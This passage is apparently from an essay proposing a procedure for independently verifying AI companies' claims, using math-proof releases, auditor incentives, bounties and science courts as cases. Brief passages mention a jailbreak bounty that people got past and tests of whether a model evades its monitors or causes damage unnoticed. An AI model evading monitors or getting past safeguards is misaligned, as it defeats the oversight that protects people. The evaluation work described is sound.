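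An agreed list of what to publish makes omissions easier to interpret. Because AGMAI had asked for the prompts behind every result, anyone can see that they are missing for 362 of the 372 problems. Prompts are easy to publish and unlikely to be dangerous, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument gives readers some reason to suspect that the missing ones would make the results look less impressive. But OpenAI may only have wanted to keep a useful method from its competitors.

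### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own checker comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left about half of them under the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, with a fixed fee that covered the cost of a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors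 more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The reduction matters because audits could become more honest without changing what the plants do.

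The most relevant lesson for AI is that the auditors' dishonesty came largely from the arrangement they worked under. Auditors from the same profession, in the same state and years, reported much more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results support most of these proposals, but they can't show which part of the reform matters most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

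Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI audits. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and repeat a measurement the same week, but no instrument measures whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. A second team could catch invented or careless results by rerunning a random selection of an auditor's tests on a model. It wouldn't catch a badly designed test, because both teams would get the same misleading answer.

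Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies and few organisations that can assess them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, whereas most AI evaluators outside Europe have no such authority behind them and work at a company's invitation.

Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR says that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to give it access. A company that can decline to renew that access has much the same power over an evaluator as a Gujarati factory had over its auditor. For AI, the equivalent of the central fund would be a right of access that doesn't depend on whether the company liked the last report.

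### What checkers stand to lose

Academic careers reward new results, so researchers have little to gain from confirming someone else's proof. Referees are usually anonymous and unpaid. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mathematician David Bessis imagined someone casually announcing a famous proof on social media, and asked what incentive anyone would then have "to sort out the mess".

The work of checking a paper can also suddenly lose its value if someone proves a stronger result. Six weeks after OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function appeared, Alpöge released his proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies the paper's main result. A mathematician who had spent those six weeks verifying the paper might have learned some useful ideas but would have had little to publish.

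Few people are trusted to check claims, and the same ones are asked repeatedly. Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood commented on OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, and by September both were advising on how to release the next results. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the nine advisers are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. They are in a strong position to criticise OpenAI, as their opening request to stop testing showed. But they can afford to work unpaid because they have professorships, and volunteers in that position can't check every claim.

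Other checkers need something from the developer. Buzzard had to borrow a machine from Anthropic to compile the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Moshkovitz used Astra, an OpenAI product, to make sense of an OpenAI paper. If Astra had made the same mistake about the proof as the model that wrote it, she might not have noticed.

Confidentiality terms can stop a checker from reporting a problem, or even from saying publicly who is paying, as happened with FrontierMath. Former employees are often well placed to judge a company's safety claims, but Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

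Testers outside the company can lose their accounts. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus described in *IEEE Spectrum* how Southen had got the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. A ban takes the company almost no effort and can end a study halfway through. Nobody knows how many testers have decided not to publish something because of that risk, since there is no record of those decisions.

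### Paying for errors

An *error bounty* is a reward for finding a mistake. Neither academic credit nor a friendly relationship with the developer gives a checker this incentive.

The rarer errors are, the larger the bounty for finding one has to be. Suppose that checking one of OpenAI's papers takes 40 hours, that a checker's time is worth $100 an hour and that 5% of the papers have a serious error. Each check then costs $4,000 and finds an error one time in 20 on average, so the bounty has to be about $80,000 for the checker to break even. Paying for all 36 errors would cost about $2.9 million, the same as paying a flat $4,000 for each of the 722 papers. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a proper check of the whole release would cost millions of dollars, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did.

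Most people can't afford to check 20 papers in the hope of being paid for finding one error, even if the total pay would be the same as with a fee for every check. A fee for every check plus a bonus for serious errors works better. ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers of published research this way. However, it needs the original authors to cooperate, so it may miss the papers that most need checking.

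The evidence on bounties for AI safety is encouraging but mixed. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a single method of getting a guarded model to answer ten questions about dangerous topics. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody succeeded. When the company opened a revised version to the public in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels within about a week, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The versions differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but an unclaimed bounty is still evidence only that the people who tried for it failed.

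Bounties also attract junk reports. The developers of curl, a program widely used to transfer data over the internet, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many written by AI. Sorting false alarms from real errors is itself unpaid checking. The organisers of a bounty for errors in proofs could limit worthless reports by requiring people to identify the exact step that fails and to pay a small deposit, which they get back if the report is reasonable.

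### Protecting and funding checkers

Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established good practice. There is a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That removed a serious threat, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

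Changing copyright law may not help much with account bans. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who test AI models for bias and similar problems, partly because the obstacles they described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. To prevent such bans, companies would have to promise not to suspend testers who follow published rules, or a different law would have to require this. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so it doesn't cover outside evaluators.

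Pooled funding deals with the problem the Gujarat experiment exposed. Companies pay into a common fund, and somebody else chooses the checkers. AGMAI wants existing non-profit bodies, which already know how to give out grants, to decide how to spend AI companies' money on understanding their results. OpenAI's promise to fund workshops and conferences doesn't specify who will choose them. A company that picks which of its results get a conference could steer attention towards its best work.

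In the United States, companies hire their own financial auditors, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those auditors' work. A compulsory fee on listed companies funds most of this oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

There is some evidence that these inspections work. Some countries barred the PCAOB from inspecting local audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The study was observational, and countries that block inspections may differ in other ways, but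 the result agrees with what happened in Gujarat when engineers repeated the auditors' measurements.

A voluntary pool to fund checking would be fragile in AI, because two or three companies would supply most of the money and could leave if they disliked the results. A compulsory fee avoids this problem, and it could rise with the number and importance of the claims a company makes.

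## A step-by-step procedure for settling disputed claims

A fund can pay the checkers, but somebody still has to fix what they are checking, get them the evidence and decide when the dispute is over. Mathematicians, AI evaluators and regulators have already tried most of the steps this would take, usually one or two at a time. Nobody has run all nine of these steps on a single claim by an AI company:

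| Step | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| 1. Register the claim, its kind and its refuting conditions | Only a proposal for developers' claims, though First Proof's contributors recorded their expectations in advance |
| 2. Freeze the statement | For theorems stated in Lean |
| 3. Deposit the evidence | In part, by OpenAI in October and by Anthropic for its incidents |
| 4. Let a third party appoint and pay the checkers | For factories in Gujarat, but not for leading AI companies |
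| 5. Check independently | For the Kepler conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis |
| 6. Require objections to name a specific step | A habit in mathematics, which nobody enforces |
| 7. Set deadlines for replies | In computer security, but only a proposal for AI claims |
| 8. Publish a verdict with dissents | In part, by the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| 9. Reopen the case on new evidence | A habit in mathematics, and METR has updated one of its reviews |

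An existing non-profit body could act as registrar. It would keep the record and appoint the checkers, but it wouldn't judge the claims itself.

### From announcement to evidence

The developer first splits its announcement into separate claims. For each one, it states whether the claim is about a particular result, a capability, provenance or safety, and what would refute it. In a case like Kevin Weil's post of October 2025, OpenAI would have had to say whether "found" meant proved or located. If the developer can't say what would refute a claim, the registrar should reject it. The company could still announce the claim, but journalists would know that nobody was going to check it.

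Next, the registrar freezes the claim's wording and, if the claim is about a model, the exact model version. Otherwise the claim can change unannounced during the dispute. The rating Meta advertised was for a version of Maverick that nobody could download, and Mochizuki's Lean code starts from a theorem that isn't in his published papers. Such a change may be an improvement, but the new claim needs its own entry, and the old one should still get a verdict. By 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen of the manuscripts it had released two days earlier, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). A report on one of those papers is hard to use unless the checker states which version they read.

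The developer then deposits its evidence. Most disputes about who did the work lasted because records were missing. For mathematics, AGMAI has already written most of a deposit list. It asks for the prompts, the number of failures, the model's name, the time taken, the estimated cost and an account of how the company came to use AI on each problem. Formal proofs should come with a challenge file for comparator. The repository should give every paper a permanent identifier and record later changes. AGMAI also encourages companies to include the model's unedited output, which outside experts never saw for the unit distance proof.

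A company that announces a result should deposit the evidence by a fixed deadline. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but mathematicians had to wait about two weeks for the papers. That delay is tolerable, but without a deadline, a company could claim to have solved a famous problem and leave everyone else unsure whether to keep working on it.

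Much of the evidence for a safety claim can't be public. The developer could leave that evidence with the registrar or in a secure room, and publish a list of it. Readers would then at least know what they hadn't seen, as they do from METR's table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

### Checking, objecting and replying

The developer shouldn't choose its own checkers. OpenAI picked the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, and Mochizuki's own institute publishes the journal that accepted his papers. Neither choice shows that anyone did a bad job, but each gives outsiders reason to question the checking. Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where there were many auditors. For a frontier AI audit there may be only three or four qualified groups, so the registrar might have to name one and let each side object to it once, with reasons.

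Paying the checkers may not be enough for academics, who need publications. Thirty-two mathematicians who met in October 2026 proposed also giving professional credit for such work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that large groups list who did the investigation, analysis and validation, as laboratory scientists often do. It also recommends that departments give credit in hiring for turning a verified AI proof into something people can read.

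Checkers should work separately at first and write down their findings before they compare them. They should also use different methods where they can, because several approvals are weaker evidence if the checkers share a blind spot. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to define their own measures and criteria. If a company chose the tests, a second team that reruns them will repeat any mistake in that choice.

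An objection has to name the step that fails, which might be an inference, a number or a missing record. Wiles could respond to Katz because Katz had questioned a particular argument. To be fair to critics, the rule must not protect vague papers, such as the ones Mihalis Dafermos read in October. "This passage doesn't say anything definite enough to check" must therefore count as a specific objection too, and the author then has to rewrite the passage. Defenders have to be specific as well. Mochizuki's complaint that his critics had simplified his theory is useful only if he says where the simplified version differs from the original and how the proof depends on the difference.

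Developers need deadlines for replying to critics. Google published its chip-design method in 2021 and later complained that critics hadn't pre-trained the network, but it didn't release a pre-trained network until September 2024. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer could have 30 days to produce a record it already holds, and longer to repair an argument. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions, which is about the right scope for a reply.

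Missing a deadline shouldn't make a claim false. Wiles needed about a year to get around the gap in his proof. Under a 90-day rule, the checkers would have correctly ruled the 1993 argument incomplete, and he could then have registered the new proof in 1994.

### Five verdicts

The checkers publish a verdict on each registered claim, with their reasons and a list of the parts each of them examined. Anyone who disagrees writes a dissent. This is partly to stop experts from leaving silently, as many did over the abc conjecture. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they gave a reason under each of Buzzard's four questions, so a doubter could challenge one answer without rejecting the rest.

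Five verdicts would cover the cases that have come up so far. This classification is a proposal:

| Verdict | Meaning | A claim that would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim holds as worded | Alpöge's Lean code proves the Riemann hypothesis |
| Confirmed in part | A narrower claim holds, and the verdict states it | AlphaChip produces usable layouts and beats the best older methods |
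| Refuted | Somebody has observed a refuting condition | GPT-5 solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems |
| Unresolved | The checkers have the evidence that exists and still can't decide | Mochizuki's papers prove the abc conjecture |
| Not checkable with the access given | Somebody holds evidence that could decide the claim, and the checkers can't see it | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof owed nothing to Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work |

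The last two verdicts both leave a claim open, but they are separate because they call for different next steps. Anyone can read Mochizuki's papers, but they are missing an argument, which he or somebody else has to find through more research. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, more thinking by mathematicians won't help, because the relevant evidence is in OpenAI's training data and access logs, which the company would have to hand over.

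Combining them would also reward secrecy. Suppose 100 claims are still open. In 40 cases the developer disclosed everything and the experts still can't decide, and half of these claims are true. In the other 60 the developer withheld a decisive record, and only 30% are true. Under a single label, 38 of the 100 open claims are true, so a reader would give each one a 38% chance. With separate labels, the reader would give 50% to the developers who disclosed everything and 30% to those who didn't. (The numbers are invented, but the direction will be the same whenever companies are more likely to withhold records that look bad.)

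Checkers could abuse the verdict by always asking for one more document, so they should have to name the missing item and say how it could change their decision. The developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as keeping instructions for a weapon secret. The verdict stays the same, because it describes what the checkers could establish, not whether the developer behaved well. Goyal and colleagues mention a related proposal, "audit cards", which would have every evaluation state what kind of access the evaluator had.

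A case reopens when somebody produces something new, such as a document, a test run or an error in the reasoning. Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years when Heawood found an error in it. Repeating an old argument doesn't reopen a case, since otherwise a well-funded party could keep it open forever. Verdicts about models should also expire automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings, because an accurate verdict can become misleading within days or weeks.

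### The science court

The best-known attempt to settle technical disputes by a formal procedure is the science court, proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) set out the proposal. A presidential advisory group recommended trying it, though people still disagreed about whether testimony should be oral or written (*Advisory group recommends test of science court*, Physics Today, 1976).

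A case would begin when a government body had to choose between opposing scientific claims and paid for a hearing. As Physics Today described it in May 1976, advocates for the two sides would agree on the question and choose judges who were scientists but not specialists in the disputed subject. The advocates and judges would set aside whatever nobody contested. Each side would then cross-examine the other's witnesses, and the judges would report what they took to be the facts, without recommending a policy.

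The closest thing to a real trial came in spring 1977, when the US Department of Energy used a similar procedure to assess eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) covers it in an accompanying story. Each design had advocates, usually people who had helped develop it, and critics assigned to find its weaknesses. A panel scored the physics, the technology and how desirable the finished reactor would be. The department chose this procedure because it thought ordinary peer review would take too long.

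It worked fairly well. James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, said that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that some critics changed sides when an advocate produced good evidence. He also said that some critics hadn't taken the job seriously enough. He thought the valuable part was the close examination of each design, not the scores.

The other attempt was in western Minnesota, where two electric utilities wanted to run a 172-mile high-voltage line diagonally across farms. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it. The utilities accepted the topic. The farmers wanted the court to also consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, and whether the utilities should be able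 to take their land, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused both requests, and the court never met.

Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, academics who interviewed the protesters, concluded that the farmers had always cared more about losing land without their consent than about health. A panel of scientists couldn't rule on that objection. Kantrowitz's explanation was that the Department of Energy had enough power to impose the procedure and the governor didn't. Both explanations seem right. The fusion researchers presumably also cooperated because the department was deciding which of their designs to support.

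Even the threat of a hearing may have helped bring about agreement. In early 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer. By his own account, the possibility was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines. But the United States never set up a permanent science court.

Safety claims about AI mix facts and values, as the power line case did. Checkers should determine how often a model tries to evade its monitors, but not whether a company should be allowed to take that risk with other people's lives. A panel that tried to answer both questions would give the losing side a good reason to reject its factual findings.

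### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and publish the result together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea, and in 2001 he published an example with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that after reading about Linda, a politically active former student, many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the mistake disappears if the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. He and Kahneman agreed on experiments, with Mellers as arbiter. They still disagreed on some points after seeing the results.

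The three also proposed rules for others to follow. The arbiter records each side's predictions in advance, so that nobody can misremember them. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive and that each side may propose another. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating.

People who have tried adversarial collaboration seldom give up their theories. In a survey of participants, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's idea holds, which is progress even though neither side won. These figures probably overstate how often the method changes minds, because people who agree to work with an opponent are likely to be more open-minded than those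 who refuse.

Agreeing on a test can also weaken it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from a collaboration between supporters of different theories of consciousness. Every theory had to make a prediction about every experiment, so some of the tests could end up addressing side issues, where a wrong prediction would count little against the theory. A developer and its critics could easily agree on a safety test with the same weakness.

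The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the most relevant case for AI. The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022 and found large disagreements about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

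Neither group moved much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of the method. The two groups disagreed about what would happen after 2030, and about how far to trust a theoretical argument over the historical rarity of catastrophes. Their differences about the next few years were too small to explain the gap, and the researchers didn't think the participants had misunderstood one another or failed to engage. Answering one of the best short-term questions the researchers found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

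Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and would multiply that figure by ten if a certain warning sign appeared. If the sign did appear, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.2%, still far below 20%. The disagreement was also partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe over the next thousand years.

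A procedure for settling claims therefore shouldn't depend on the opponents agreeing at the end. They can help choose the tests and record their predictions, but other people have to give the verdict. The study also suggests which claims to accept for adjudication. "The monitors miss no more than 1% of planted actions" is suitable, but "AI will probably not destroy humanity this century" isn't, because no observation expected soon would change either side's view much.

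### "The model proved these theorems, most from a single prompt"

OpenAI made roughly this claim on 6 October 2026. It has to be split into at least two entries, one about the proofs and one about where they came from.

The phrase "these theorems" covers 372 groups of results. Read as a single claim that every proof is valid, it failed within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One sign error would refute that claim even if hundreds of other proofs were good, so the registrar should require a separate entry for each theorem. The papers are public, so no entry needs to stop for lack of access.

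The manuscripts stop at the checking step instead, because there are so many of them. Signal Desk gives OpenAI's count of 300 main results formalized in Lean, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code for something other than the paper's main theorem. Checkers could confirm the other 250 or so fairly quickly by going through his four questions for each. The other manuscripts stay unresolved until specialists can check them. For the release as a whole, the verdict would be "confirmed in part", with a list.

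The checkers would have to confirm that the proof is sound, not just that its result is true. The main result of OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is now certainly true, because it follows from the Riemann hypothesis. But the claim is that OpenAI's model *proved* this result in October, and a later proof by somebody else can't show that the model's 199-page argument is sound.

The registrar has trouble freezing the provenance claim because two reports word it differently. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that "most results" came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all". If 100 of the 372 results had needed a second prompt, "most" would be true and "almost all" false. "Single prompt" also needs a definition. A prompt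 might be one sentence or ten pages of hints, and OpenAI might have sent the same prompt fifty times and kept the best answer.

Once the wording is fixed, the reviewer would need only a modest random sample of results and would read the complete log for each. If at least 33 of 50 came from a single prompt, the reviewer could be fairly sure that more than half of all the results did, because if the true share were half, a sample would include that many less than 2% of the time. "Almost all" is harder to establish. If it means at least 95%, the reviewer would need about 60 logs with no exceptions.

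OpenAI hasn't published those logs. The ten summaries of the model's reasoning that it chose to release can't replace them, because a summary can leave out a second prompt. The claim stops at the deposit of evidence, so the verdict is "not checkable with the access given", and the missing item is a random sample of complete logs. OpenAI says it is working towards releasing the model. Outsiders could then test how often a single prompt is enough, but without the logs they still couldn't see what happened in September, and a later version of the model might have trained on the published proofs.

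### "The risk of catastrophic harm from this model's misalignment is low"

Anthropic's August risk report makes this claim about the models it had on 15 July. The list of models is easy to freeze, but the word "low" is ambiguous. One reader may take it to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in a hundred thousand. Evidence that adequately supports the first figure could provide almost no support for the second. "Low" also suggests that the risk is acceptable, which isn't for the checkers to decide. The registrar should ask for a range of probabilities and the period they cover.

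Nobody can name an outcome that would refute the whole claim and still be tolerable, so the procedure has to be applied to its parts. Anthropic had already divided its argument into eight claims, and some of them suit the procedure well. For example, a tester can try to get the model to do serious damage unnoticed, or plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors miss.

A reader with only the public report can't take the case past the deposit of evidence. One of the two main models was unreleased, so outsiders couldn't test what it could do. The public version also leaves out the examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The verdict for that reader is therefore "not checkable with the access given".

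METR could take the case further, but its review didn't satisfy the step about appointing checkers. It reviewed the report by agreement with Anthropic, which could have vetoed the review. METR raised specific objections, and Anthropic replied. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Given the access they had, the verdict would be "unresolved", with a note that the checkers leaned towards the claim.

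The difference between the two verdicts is useful here. Anthropic could change the first one by showing more people what METR saw. It couldn't change the second one that way, because more copies of the same evidence won't help if a dangerous model would have produced much the same evidence. That requires better tests. (METR called its review "relatively lightweight", so a deeper one might have got further with the methods that already exist.)

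### Objections to the procedure

New models may appear every month, but METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a company may have replaced a model twice by the time checkers finish with it. This isn't a serious problem for formal proofs, since the Lean community needed only a day for 17 million lines. Brundage and colleagues have a partial answer for other claims. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving things in depth, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would monitor fast-moving things automatically and start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. This would save a lot of repeated work, but it wouldn't solve the problem for safety claims. If a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, the old findings won't cover it, and somebody has to choose between delaying the release and releasing without a verdict.

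The companies might also capture the procedure. AGMAI shows how a group can protect itself. Its unpaid members chose to form an independent group instead of an advisory board for OpenAI, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives them legal and technical support, as Hairer explains. OpenAI still mentioned their advice in its October announcement, while declining their request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. Even without corrupting its advisers, a company can follow only the advice that suits it and mention them in its press release. Publishing reasons and dissents makes this easier to notice, but it doesn't enlarge the small pool of people who understand the models, many of whom have worked for one of the companies or may want to. Part of this objection therefore stands as well.

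A "confirmed" label may lend a claim more authority than the checking justifies. Harvard CMSA says that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces" authors' responsibility for their papers, and people tend to forget this. Mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups for about twenty years while the published proof had a gap, and an official certificate would hardly have encouraged them to look for it. The procedure can include the limits of the check in the verdict, for example "confirmed for this version, with this harness, on a budget of $300 per problem". A journalist may still quote only the word "confirmed". That is a drawback, but the companies' own announcements already carry a good deal of authority without any of these checks, so this objection seems the weakest of the four.

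The most serious difficulty is that developers may not take part. They do when it suits them. OpenAI accepted First Proof's terms, under which outsiders ran its public model, and Anthropic has given METR desks and computers. Pressure also helps. OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's future members in response to an open letter signed by more than two dozen Fields medallists, according to Hairer and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). But a week after AGMAI asked for a summary of the model's reasoning with every result, OpenAI published summaries for only ten of its October results.

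A registrar could go ahead without the developer by taking the claim from the company's announcement, inviting the company to correct the wording, and appointing checkers anyway, much as Mellers's rules let an arbiter publish with only one side. This works well for a theorem, because the proof is public. For a safety claim, the checkers would usually have to return "not checkable with the access given". That verdict is worth publishing, but it hurts a company only if customers, insurers or governments act on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems and to settle what insurers may exclude from their policies, which would give the verdict some financial consequences. Those are proposals, and a company with enough other customers could ignore them. Kantrowitz's explanation of what happened in Minnesota applies here too. The procedure needs somebody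 with the power to demand the decisive evidence when it is inside the company.
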